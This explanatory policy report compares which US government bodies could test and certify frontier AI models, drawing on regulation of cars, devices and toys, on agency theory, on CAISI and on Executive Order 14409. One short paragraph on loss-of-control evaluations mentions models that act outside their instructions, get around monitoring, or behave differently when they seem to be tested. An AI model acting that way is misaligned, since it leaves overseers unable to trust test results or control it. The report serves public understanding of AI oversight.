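# Which Government Body Should Test and Certify AI Systems for Safety?

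## What powers are being allocated, and what kinds of body can hold them?

AI safety testing is the structured examination of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. It mainly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that build these models already run many such tests, or evaluations, before release. Several governments now want to run their own tests, or at least have someone other than the maker check the companies' tests. They therefore have to decide which body writes the standard, which runs the tests, which decides what follows from a bad result, and which enforces that decision.

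Governments have given this work to different kinds of body. The United States tests frontier models through CAISI, a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards institute. (The centre's official initials have been CAISSI since autumn 2026.) Britain set up a dedicated AI Security Institute. The European Union divides the supervision of AI between the European Commission and national authorities. Arrangements in older industries vary even more and have had decades to settle, so they are a good place to see which powers a government hands over when it makes a body responsible for safety.

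### Eight powers in one phrase

"Safety authority" covers at least eight powers: setting standards, testing, accrediting testers, certifying, approving release, watching the market, investigating incidents and buying. An agency can have some of these powers without the others.

Several of these powers belong to what engineers and trade officials call conformity assessment, which means showing that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, describes the usual sequence. Someone writes a standard. Someone examines the product and gathers evidence, and someone uses that evidence to decide whether the product meets the standard and issues a formal statement if it does. Later checks, called surveillance, establish whether the statement is still true.

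Whoever writes the standard decides what a pass means. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot standard meant to ensure electrical safety fails if it covers the cord but omits the heating element, however carefully the laboratory tests the pot. They also prefer performance standards (a water pipe must withstand a certain pressure) to design standards (the pipe must be copper of a certain gauge), because a design standard rules out better ways of making the product.

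In the international vocabulary that the primer follows, a test only determines some characteristic of a product by a specified method. A laboratory can report the pressure at which a pipe burst without anyone having decided whether the pipe may be sold. A body that can only test therefore produces information, and the effect of that information depends on who receives it. An accreditor examines the laboratory or certifier, rather than the product, and confirms that it is competent.

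Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. The Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches* reserves the word for third parties, meaning neither the maker nor the buyer. Under this usage, a maker that tests its own goods and declares that they comply is not certifying them, and neither is a buyer that tests what it buys. American car law, however, has makers "certify" their own vehicles. Approval, by contrast, is government permission that a product must have before anyone may sell it.

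Once a product is in use, a market surveillance body can check it and order a correction or a recall. An incident investigator finds out why something failed. Some governments keep that job separate from the regulator, because lax regulation may be one of the causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates crashes but writes no safety rules. Purchasing is also a power, because a government is often a large customer and can refuse to buy anything that has not passed a test. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) lists procurement requirements, along with legislation and regulations, among the purposes for which agencies use conformity assessment.

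### Cars, medical devices, toys and lifts

In the United States, no government body approves a car's safety before it is sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Transportation Department, writes the federal safety standards, which a 1966 statute requires to be practicable and stated in objective terms. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) states that the agency does not certify vehicles or issue type approvals, which are certificates that governments in other countries grant for a vehicle model.

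NHTSA's leverage comes afterwards, when it runs compliance tests and works with customs officers to prevent the permanent import of non-complying vehicles. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect or a breach of the standards must notify the agency and the owners and provide a remedy, and it risks civil penalties if it fails to notify them. As ABC News points out in a comparison with AI in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the agency also runs crash tests with dummies and shares the data with the public. Buyers can therefore avoid a weak design even where the law permits it.

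In a notice on its standards, NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the official test procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing. A manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that those procedures can be run on it. It may therefore certify a car of unusual design even if the official test cannot be run on that car, and the agency has to work out later how to enforce the standard. This matters for any product that changes quickly.

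Medical devices are regulated in nearly the opposite way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally has to clear or approve a device before sale unless the risk is very low, and FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains how the requirements increase with risk. The maker of a high-risk device, such as one that sustains life, must demonstrate that it is safe and effective to obtain premarket approval. The maker of a low-to-moderate-risk device that resembles one already on sale can use the 510(k) route, which requires only "substantial equivalence" to the older device. Low-to-moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor have a separate route.

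The FDA judges evidence submitted by a device's maker rather than testing the device itself. A 510(k) submission averages more than 1,000 pages. Because this route compares a new device with an existing one, the new device can inherit whatever reviewers missed in the old one. To limit this, the FDA bars unsatisfactory devices from serving as comparators. It has barred 1,758 since 1976, 84 percent of them since 2012. The agency also reports that fewer than 2 percent of 510(k) devices face a recall in the two more serious classes in any year. That is somewhat reassuring, but the agency is reporting on its own decisions, and recalls cover only the failures that somebody noticed. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) stresses that review before sale and control after sale were "intended to operate together". A country that adopted only the review would lack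 the later controls that catch reviewers' mistakes.

The European Union spreads the powers more widely than either American system. Legislators set broad essential safety requirements. European standards organisations, which are not government departments, write the technical detail, and the law presumes that a product complies if its maker follows their standards. According to the European Commission, a toy maker can either check its own product against the European standards or go to a notified body, an organisation, usually private, that a member state has authorised to assess products. For lifts, *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) always requires a notified body, which may inspect the finished lift, verify a single unit or assess the firm's quality system. The installer still signs the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for the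 lift.

An assessor whose client is the manufacturer has a reason to be lenient, and EU law surrounds it with a good deal of machinery. The toy rules that apply from August 2030, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), show how much:

- A national accreditation body must attest that the assessor is competent.
- A notifying authority in the member state then puts the assessor forward, and the Commission and the other states have two months to object. The authority may not sell assessments or commercial consultancy itself.
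- The pay of the assessor's top managers and assessment staff may not depend on how many assessments they make or how these turn out.
- If a market surveillance authority tells the assessor that a toy it certified breaks the essential safety requirements, the assessor must withdraw the certificate.

The Commission also has a reserve power to act, under certain conditions, on toys that meet every particular safety requirement but are still dangerous. This lets it respond when the standard itself is wrong.

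The European Commission warns that "voluntary certificates" issued outside this system for products such as lifts do not prove compliance and have no value when market surveillance or customs authorities make their checks. Governments can also waive the normal assessment. *Ensuring lift safety*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, describes rules that let a member state temporarily authorise crisis-relevant equipment without it, once the EU has activated an emergency mode. This power to waive a test is easy to overlook, and it can undo most of the other powers.

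### What a frontier model evaluation looks for

Testers of frontier models look for dangerous capabilities and dangerous behaviour. Cyber evaluations measure whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, often by giving it a task in a simulated network. Biological and chemical evaluations measure how much a model could help someone make a weapon, either by asking it expert questions or by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Loss-of-control evaluations examine whether a model acts outside its instructions, gets around monitoring, or behaves differently when the setting looks like a test.

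Some safety tests require knowledge that governments keep secret. To judge whether a model's advice about a nerve agent would work, an examiner needs chemical weapons knowledge, much of which is held in state laboratories. A realistic cyber test may use software flaws that an intelligence agency has not disclosed. The results can be as sensitive as the questions, since a full record of how a model produced a working attack is close to a set of instructions. Such tests require secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Testers also have reason to keep questions private because once they circulate publicly, the next model may have trained on the answers. Loss-of-control tests depend less on state secrets and more on deep access to the model, for example to versions without safeguards.

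American car law requires standards to be stated in objective terms, so a carmaker can read a standard and measure its own car against it. Secrecy fits poorly with that principle. Under US Executive Order 14409, a model counts as a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so a developer without access to the threshold cannot tell for itself whether a model is covered.

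### The kinds of body

A *standards institute* such as NIST has expertise in measurement and is used to working with industry, but it is usually weak on enforcement. NIST's guidance on conformity assessment (NIST, 2000), for example, advised federal agencies that often had regulatory powers NIST lacked. A *security agency* such as the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has classified information and secure facilities, but outsiders can check little of what it does.

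NHTSA and the FDA are *sector regulators*. Each has legal powers over one field and knows it well, which makes them an awkward fit for general-purpose models that are used in every field. An *independent commission*, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a regulator led by several members with fixed terms, which are meant to protect it from daily politics. How independent it is depends on how freely the courts let a president dismiss its members.

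A *ministry* answers to an elected government through its minister, and it is often also responsible for promoting the industry. The *head of government's office* can make other departments cooperate, but it rarely has laboratories, and its staff tend to leave with their leader. A *purchasing agency*, such as the General Services Administration, which buys for US civilian agencies, can influence a company only as far as the company wants the sale. A *private body under state supervision*, such as a notified body, can add capacity that the state lacks, but the state has to supervise it, as the toy rules illustrate.

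These kinds of body overlap, since NIST and NHTSA are each inside a ministry. A body's formal place in government also doesn't settle who is in charge of it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI, which is formally part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this arrangement will let politics influence the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

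### Where a power comes from

Two bodies assigned the same task can differ greatly in what they can make a company do. Much of the difference comes from the legal source of their power. The table shows the legal position in the United States.

| Source | What it lets the holder compel | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Duties on every company within its scope, with penalties that courts will enforce | The legislature repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down |
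| Executive order | Action by agencies under the president; duties on companies only where a statute already allows them | A president revokes it |
| Contract | Whatever the supplier agreed to, on pain of losing payment or the contract | It expires, or a party ends it under its terms |
| Voluntary agreement | Nothing, beyond what reputation enforces | Either side leaves |

The car and device regulators both get their powers from statutes. American oversight of frontier models has relied heavily on weaker sources of authority. President Biden's 2023 AI order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial mobilisation. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Under Biden, leading companies also agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the new centre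 at Commerce. The pact of September 2026, in which Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", is also voluntary. As of early November, ABC News noted, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

A statute does not guarantee a strong testing body, however. Without changing the law, a legislature can cut the body's budget, or a government can leave its top post empty. The law may also give a testing centre a name and a budget but put no duty on developers, in which case the centre must ask companies for permission to see their models.

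## Why does it matter which agency holds the power?

Two agencies with the same legal powers can use them very differently. Suppose a government puts one testing office in a department whose minister takes credit for exports, and another in a department whose minister would have to resign after an accident. The two staffs may be equally competent and honest, but their superiors will tell them different things about how long a test should take. Economists, political scientists and lawyers have studied such differences for decades, mostly without AI in mind, and much of their work starts from an ordinary management problem.

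### Effort goes where someone is counting

An employer who cannot watch a worker all day has to reward what she can measure. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent, and they treat a legislature and the agencies it creates in the same way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. (One South Carolina teacher went further in 1989 and gave her pupils the answers.)

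In the simplest version of the model, the agent spends effort t₁ on one task and t₂ on another. The principal pays a fixed wage plus α₁ for each unit of measured performance on task 1 and α₂ for each unit on task 2. The effort costs the agent C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on the total, and each extra hour is harder than the one before. The agent keeps working at a task until the reward for a little more effort just equals the cost of that effort. An agent who does some of both tasks must therefore satisfy

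α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂,

where C′ is the cost of one more unit of effort. In words, the last hour must earn the same return in either task. If task 1 pays even slightly more, the agent moves all of the effort there.

If the principal cannot measure task 2 at all, α₂ is zero. A principal who wants both tasks done must then also set α₁ to zero and pay a flat wage, even if she can measure task 1 perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. The homeowner also wants care and helpful advice, which are hard to measure, and a bonus for speed would draw the contractor's effort away from them. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, so their contracts often reward punctuality.

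The flat wage works only because the model assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the principal asks. The case for a flat wage is also weaker when the tasks compete less directly. If effort on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable task helps with both.

This gives a reason for the EU toy rule on assessors' pay, since it is easy to count assessments but hard to measure how carefully each one was done. Similarly, anyone can count the models an AI testing body has examined, but few people can tell whether it looked for the right dangers.

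Holmstrom and Milgrom also model a principal with two agents, who should give one the easily measured tasks, with strong rewards, and the other the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak rewards. Neither agent then has a reason to neglect hard-to-measure tasks for easily measured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that some tasks cannot be separated, because a worker can always work faster by paying less attention to detail. A government can assign AI industry promotion and testing to different agencies, but it cannot separate the speed of testing from the care taken over it.

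### From workers to agencies

In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applied this reasoning to the US government. He predicted that agencies will do too little on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. For example, the Food and Drug Administration must keep unsafe drugs off the market and also review new drugs quickly, and the US Forest Service must provide timber and also protect the land it grows on.

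The prediction holds even if no one is corrupt or lazy. An agency that sincerely shares the legislature's goals may still drift if the legislature cannot be sure the goals are shared and has to judge the agency by visible results. Replacing bad officials with good ones would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

Biber cautions that a model of wages applies only partly to government. Civil service rules make it hard to dismiss or demote officials, and Congress does not pay an agency per unit of output. Congress can call an agency's head to an unpleasant hearing, cut the agency's budget or narrow its jurisdiction, and the president can block its initiatives or remove its political appointees. These tools are blunt, and using any of them takes up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

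Some evidence suggests that combined missions harm agencies' performance. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compares a broad set of US federal agencies and reports that those balancing more programmes perform worse. This seems to be largely because some programmes require staff to both support and restrain the same people, which leaves staff less certain how their work serves the organisation's goals. Such a comparison cannot easily rule out that legislatures give the messiest jobs to the agencies with the most programmes, but the proposed mechanism is plausible. It also suggests that the number of duties an agency has matters less than whether those duties require it to both support and restrain the same company.

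Biber sorts the possible remedies, and each has a price:

- *The legislature takes the decision back.* For decades the Forest Service decided which areas to keep free of logging, and as timber rose in value it reopened some of them. The Wilderness Act of 1964 reserved the decision to Congress, which has since had to pass dozens of statutes to add areas or change their management.
- *The legislature splits the agency.* Congress did this to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and to the immigration service in 2002. Splitting works badly when the goals concern the same object. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on one piece of land would need a coordinator, and the coordinator would face the original conflict.
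- *The legislature changes what the agency knows.* Since 1970 federal agencies have had to describe the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. To write these documents they hired biologists and other specialists, who brought different professional loyalties with them.
- *A second agency watches the first.* If it can only comment, Biber calls it an "agency as lobbyist", a term he takes from the legal scholars DeShazo and Freeman. If it can make binding findings, it is an "agency as regulator".

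Whether an agency's findings are binding or only advisory matters a good deal for AI. A testing centre that sends its results to a purchasing department is a lobbyist in this sense if the department may ignore them, and a regulator if a bad result stops the purchase. Biber expects the binding version to be more effective at securing a minimum standard, but also to require more litigation or more of the enforcer's time. According to *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, separating conflicting missions inside an organisation can lead to neglected goals or coordination failures, even when it settles the conflict.

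### Should two agencies do the same job?

In the Holmstrom and Milgrom model, it is never best to make two agents jointly responsible for one task. Each agent paid for a task bears some of the risk that the measurement is wrong, so sharing the task means paying for that risk twice. This fits the common view that duplication in government is waste, but in the model the two agents' work adds up and neither has the job of catching the other's mistakes. Safety testing differs because a second tester may see what the first one missed.

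The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in a 1969 article. He opens with a flight on which something was wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argues that an airliner is reliable because it is full of parts that can do one another's work, and that public administration should be built the same way. In a passage reproduced in *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, he adds that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors because it would have nothing to compare its results with. Landau and Chisholm later called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration in *The Arrogance of Optimism*.

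A second tester might catch dangers that the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two testers misses a real danger 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the time. Engineers use the same arithmetic when they run a service on several computers. Brooker (2023) gives the availability of N computers as 1 − (1 − A)ᴺ, where A is the availability of one. Availability rises very quickly with N, but Brooker points out that the formula holds only if the computers fail independently.

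Two testers of an AI model may well not fail independently. Suppose that in 10 percent of cases a shared cause makes both miss the danger, such as a developer giving them the same unrepresentative copy of the model. If each tester still misses 20 percent overall, each must miss about 11 percent of the remaining cases, because 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11 is roughly 0.20. The chance that both miss is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11², or about 11 percent. The second tester still helps, but this is almost three times the 4 percent expected if they failed independently, and most of it comes from the shared copy. Adding a third and a fourth tester who use that copy could never bring the rate below 10 percent.

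The figures also depend on who can stop a release. Suppose two testers each wrongly object to 10 percent of safe models, independently of each other. If either tester can block a release, they hold back 19 percent of safe models (1 − 0.9²). Requiring both to object cuts that to 1 percent, but a dangerous model is released whenever either tester misses the danger.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
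|---|---|---|
| One tester | 20% | 10% |
| Two independent testers, either can block | 4% | 19% |
| Two testers with a shared cause of error, either can block | about 11% | 19% |
| Two independent testers, both must object | 36% | 1% |

A government that adds a tester without settling this rule could end up in the last row, with two testers and dangerous releases more often than before. Which row is best depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a wrongly delayed product. Many people would accept 19 percent for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but hardly anyone would for a model whose worst fault is a rude answer.

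All of these figures assume that the testers' effort is fixed. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) criticizes earlier work on redundancy for making the same assumption. In its model, a political principal chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, while the agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the principal. Collective action problems can then arise, because each agency may leave the work to another. *Too Many Steps of Review*, published in Law & Liberty, describes a similar problem from the writer's time as a department head. Documents went through a string of reviewers and came back with glaring errors, apparently because each reviewer assumed that someone else would read them carefully.

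In the invented example, the benefit disappears if having a second tester makes both careless enough to miss 45 percent of dangers each. Together they then miss about 20 percent, the same as one careful tester alone. Overlap is therefore more likely to help when each tester has to publish or defend its own result, so that an error can be traced to the body that made it. It also helps if the testers use different methods, since two agencies that rerun the developer's own tests add little even if they work hard.

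### When the overseer sides with the overseen

Besides being distracted or careless, an agency can come to serve the industry it oversees, which is called regulatory capture. Bribery is the crude form. Officials may also hope for a job in the industry, depend on companies for information, or come to share the companies' views after many meetings with them.

Splitting an overseer's powers can make the cruder forms of collusion with firms harder. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior*, model several regulators who may each collude with a firm. A single regulator with all the monitoring powers has wide discretion, and so can offer the firm a lot. Dividing the tasks and monitoring among several regulators leaves each with less room to do favours, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. A government that divides the powers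 in advance commits itself to resisting capture.

The result assumes that regulators bargaining with the firm make "safe" offers, ones it would accept whatever its private characteristics. Dividing powers also loses some of the coordination that a single regulator could provide. And it addresses only deals, which are one route to capture among several. If both regulators recruit from the same few companies and share the companies' view of which risks are real, dividing their powers will not make them disagree. Like the unrepresentative test copy, this is a shared cause of error, but it is harder to spot.

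Lawyers had tended to call an agency independent if the president could not dismiss its leaders without good cause. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), law professor Rachel Barkow argued that this protection is not enough to keep a well-funded industry from influencing an agency. She also pointed to where the agency's money comes from and whether its officials may later work for the companies they oversaw. For AI testing, how the tester gets access to models also matters. A tester that needs the developer's agreement may worry that a harsh report will lose it access to the next model, whoever appoints its director.

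If an agency is insulated from industry influence, elected politicians may also be unable to correct it, even when it has become too cautious. The hypothetical testers who blocked 19 percent of safe models would look admirably independent to outsiders despite being too cautious.

### What falls between agencies

When powers are divided among agencies, some problems fall to more than one agency and others to none. Jacob Gersen, another legal scholar, named the second case in a 2006 article on "overlapping and underlapping" jurisdiction. Both can result from how a legislature drafts its statutes. Overlap is easy to see because two agencies respond to the same problem. Underlap may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, because each agency can reasonably read the law as assigning the matter to another.

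General-purpose AI models make underlap likely, meaning that a risk can fall outside what any agency handles. If a model gave useful advice on altering a virus, the health regulator might regard it as a software product, the security agency might wait for evidence of a hostile user, and the standards institute might only have the power to measure it. The model would stay on sale even though each agency was acting within its remit.

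One response is to merge the agencies, but that brings back the conflict of goals. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi focus more on making shared authority work. They examine tools such as duties to consult, written agreements between agencies, joint rules and direction from the president's office. None of these requires a new agency, and some need no new statute. But an agreement between agencies depends on their willingness to keep it, and direction from the president's office takes the time of a few very busy people.

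Coordination can also undo the benefit of having more than one tester. Two agencies that share a laboratory, test questions and a copy of the model will save money and seldom contradict each other, but they will also tend to make the same errors. It makes more sense for them to share findings after each has reached its own conclusion, and to agree beforehand on who acts if the conclusions differ.

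### Six tests for an allocation

These ideas suggest what to ask about any agency being considered for AI testing, but they do not show which agency is the right choice.

- Expertise: does the body employ people who can design the test and interpret the result? The specialists it hires will also influence which dangers it takes seriously, as the environmental staff did in American agencies after 1970.
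- Access: can it get the version of the model it needs, for long enough, without depending on the developer's goodwill? If there are several testers, does each check for itself that the copy is representative?
- Incentives: what earns the body its budget and its leaders their praise? If the answer is speed or industrial growth, careful testing will compete with something much easier to count.
- Independence: can the developer, or an official who wants the model released, punish the body for bad news? A second tester should also be independent of the first.
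- Power to act: who must do something after a bad result, and who may waive that duty?
- Openness: can outsiders see enough to judge the part of the work that is hard to measure? Where the details must stay secret, someone with clearance and no stake in the outcome has to be able to inspect them.

The answers can conflict. People who have built frontier models are well placed to test them but may hope to return to the companies that build them. A body with secret knowledge of weapons can ask better questions about some dangers but can publish less of what it learns. The importance of each criterion also depends on the power in question. A laboratory that only measures doesn't need authority over releases if another body must act on its results, but a body that approves releases needs both that authority and strong protection from people who want quick approval.

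## Who tests frontier AI models for the United States government?

For roughly two and a half years, the main federal tester of frontier models was a small Commerce Department office that worked with the companies' consent. In June 2026, President Trump created a second arrangement for models with strong cyber capabilities. He chose the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to lead it. The Commerce office kept its agreements with developers. Both arrangements are voluntary, but different officials run them and they cover different dangers.

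### From safety institute to CAISI

President Biden established the office as the US AI Safety Institute through his 2023 executive order on AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In 2024 it made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave NIST access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Testing before release can catch a danger while the developer can still correct it in private. Testing afterwards is useful because developers keep changing a model and users try things that nobody thought of. The Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out some frontier developers.

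In November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in agencies with specialist knowledge of weapons and other security risks. The taskforce implemented the whole-of-government approach that Biden had ordered in a national security memorandum a month earlier, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

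The institute chaired the group. Its other members included the Defense Department (with its AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department (with ten of its national laboratories), Homeland Security (with CISA) and the health department (with the National Institutes of Health). The group's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The membership suggests a division of work by hazard, with the Energy laboratories strongest on nuclear questions, the NSA on cyberattacks and the National Institutes of Health on biology. The members also planned joint risk assessments and joint red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

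The chair of such a group depends on members' willingness to lend specialists and equipment, and a member with other priorities can presumably lend less. Still, the taskforce had grown by May 2026 to include participants from more than ten agencies.

The institute survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios, CAISI was expected to shift from making AI safe to speeding it up, but it continued testing and published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek. A later secretary could presumably remake CAISI again, so its position is less secure than that of a regulator with statutory powers.

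### Agreements with five developers

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Commerce had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so CAISI now had terms with five of the leading developers. The new terms reflected the administration's AI Action Plan and Lutnick's directions to CAISI. In practice, that gave CAISI the job of studying the national security risks and capabilities of commercial models.

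The agreements allow testing before and after release, as well as related research. CAISI can test in classified settings and can study models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Suppose a model refuses to write an attack on a bank's server. A tester with only the public version cannot tell whether the model is unable to write the attack or its safeguards are blocking it. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure the model's ability, which someone could use by stealing the model or finding a way around its refusals.

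The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home within government" for this work. It also praised the voluntary approach and wanted the federal government to lead evaluation. Its support is good evidence that companies find CAISI acceptable, but weaker evidence that the tests are demanding.

It is hard to establish how much testing CAISI has done. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an item on a little-known news site, says CAISI has published more than 40 evaluations. The number may be right, but it is doubtful that all of them were published, because the programme's early agreements did not provide for public transparency. The number of models tested may also be lower, since one model can undergo several evaluations. Later work may be even harder for outsiders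 to check, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its findings. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House about that instruction.

### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. The administration had considered a 90-day review before settling on 30 days, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

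Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) names three leads: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the CISA director. They had 60 days to set up the scheme and had to consult the president's science adviser, the commerce secretary acting through the NIST director, and the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House office for cyber policy.

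The order does not name CAISI. CAISI chairs TRAINS, whose members include the NSA and CISA, but it can only advise on the new scheme, and only through its parent institute. Biber would call an agency in that position a lobbyist, because those leading the scheme must hear its advice but can ignore it.

Under section 3(a), the leads must develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the CISA director, a shorter list that does not include NIST.

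Read strictly, "such a determination" refers only to the choice of threshold. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, takes the phrase to cover the decision on each model as well. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, likewise describes the NSA as a gatekeeper. If they are right, the NSA director sets the threshold and also decides which models meet it.

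The Federation objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and the position to catch the NSA's errors. It proposes adding an intermediate assessor, drawn from government-funded research centres that already have secure facilities, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources. However, the centres already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

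Section 3(b) tells the same leads to design a voluntary framework with developers. It must let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

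The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmark. CISA, one of the three leads, is in poor condition to take on that work. It has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The center says the NSA largely escaped steep cuts but lost much of its leadership in 2025. The partnership may therefore depend heavily on one of the three leads.

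### One imagined model, from training to release

Suppose engineers at a company have nearly finished a model called Plover and notice that it is unusually good at finding flaws in old software.

1. *The company* decides whether to come forward. It cannot check Plover against the secret threshold itself. The order lets it ask "the Federal Government", without naming an office to call.
2. *Government testers* run the classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for maintaining it, but the order does not settle whose staff sit at the keyboard. The NSA is an obvious candidate. CAISI also plays a part in the framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and it already has agreements that allow classified tests.
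3. *The NSA director* decides, on the usual reading of the order, that Plover is a covered frontier model.
4. *The company* gives the government access to Plover for up to 30 days. It could offer ten days, or none. The order calls for protection of the company's secrets during this period, but it lists no tests that the government must run and sets no pass mark.
5. *The company and the government* together choose trusted partners, perhaps a bank and an electricity company, that can use Plover to repair their own systems before attackers get hold of it.
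6. *The company* releases Plover to the public. No agency has to sign anything.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so a company could hold Plover back from the public for much longer than a month, or give its partners only a weekend with it.

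If the testers in step 4 find that Plover can break into a water company's control system without help, they can tell Plover's developer, which may well delay the release. CISA can direct civilian federal agencies to strengthen their own systems. The Treasury can pass the flaws to software makers through a clearinghouse that section 2 of the order directed it to form. Section 3 gives none of them power to stop the release. Other laws may give officials that power, and the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced cyber capabilities.

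The outcome changes if Plover is mediocre at hacking but has expert knowledge of biological viruses. The threshold measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover Plover, however dangerous the model's advice on biology. CAISI could still test it under an agreement with the company, with help from the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department laboratories. If the company had no agreement, Plover could reach the public without any federal test, which is the kind of gap Gersen called underlap.

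The table sets out the powers that these arrangements give each body. Some of them have other powers under other laws.

| Body | Task | Legal basis | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models before and after release; chairs TRAINS; has a part in the new framework | Commerce secretary's decision; agreements with developers | Only what a developer has agreed to |
| NSA | Co-leads the framework; its director sets the threshold and, on the usual reading, decides which models are covered | Executive order | Nothing from developers |
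| CISA | Co-leads the framework; issues cyber defence directives | Executive order; existing statute for the directives | Action by civilian federal agencies, but nothing from developers |
| Treasury | Co-leads the framework; forms the clearinghouse for software flaws | Executive order | Nothing from developers |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser | Advise on the framework and on the NSA director's decisions | Executive order | Nothing from developers |
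| Energy laboratories, National Institutes of Health and other TRAINS members | Lend specialists and equipment | Membership of the taskforce | Nothing from developers |

Several observers doubt that companies feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with many participants could become the standard by which others judge a developer's care. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This pressure may work through reputation and fear of what else the government might do, but a developer that defies it breaks no rule in section 3.

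### The unpublished framework

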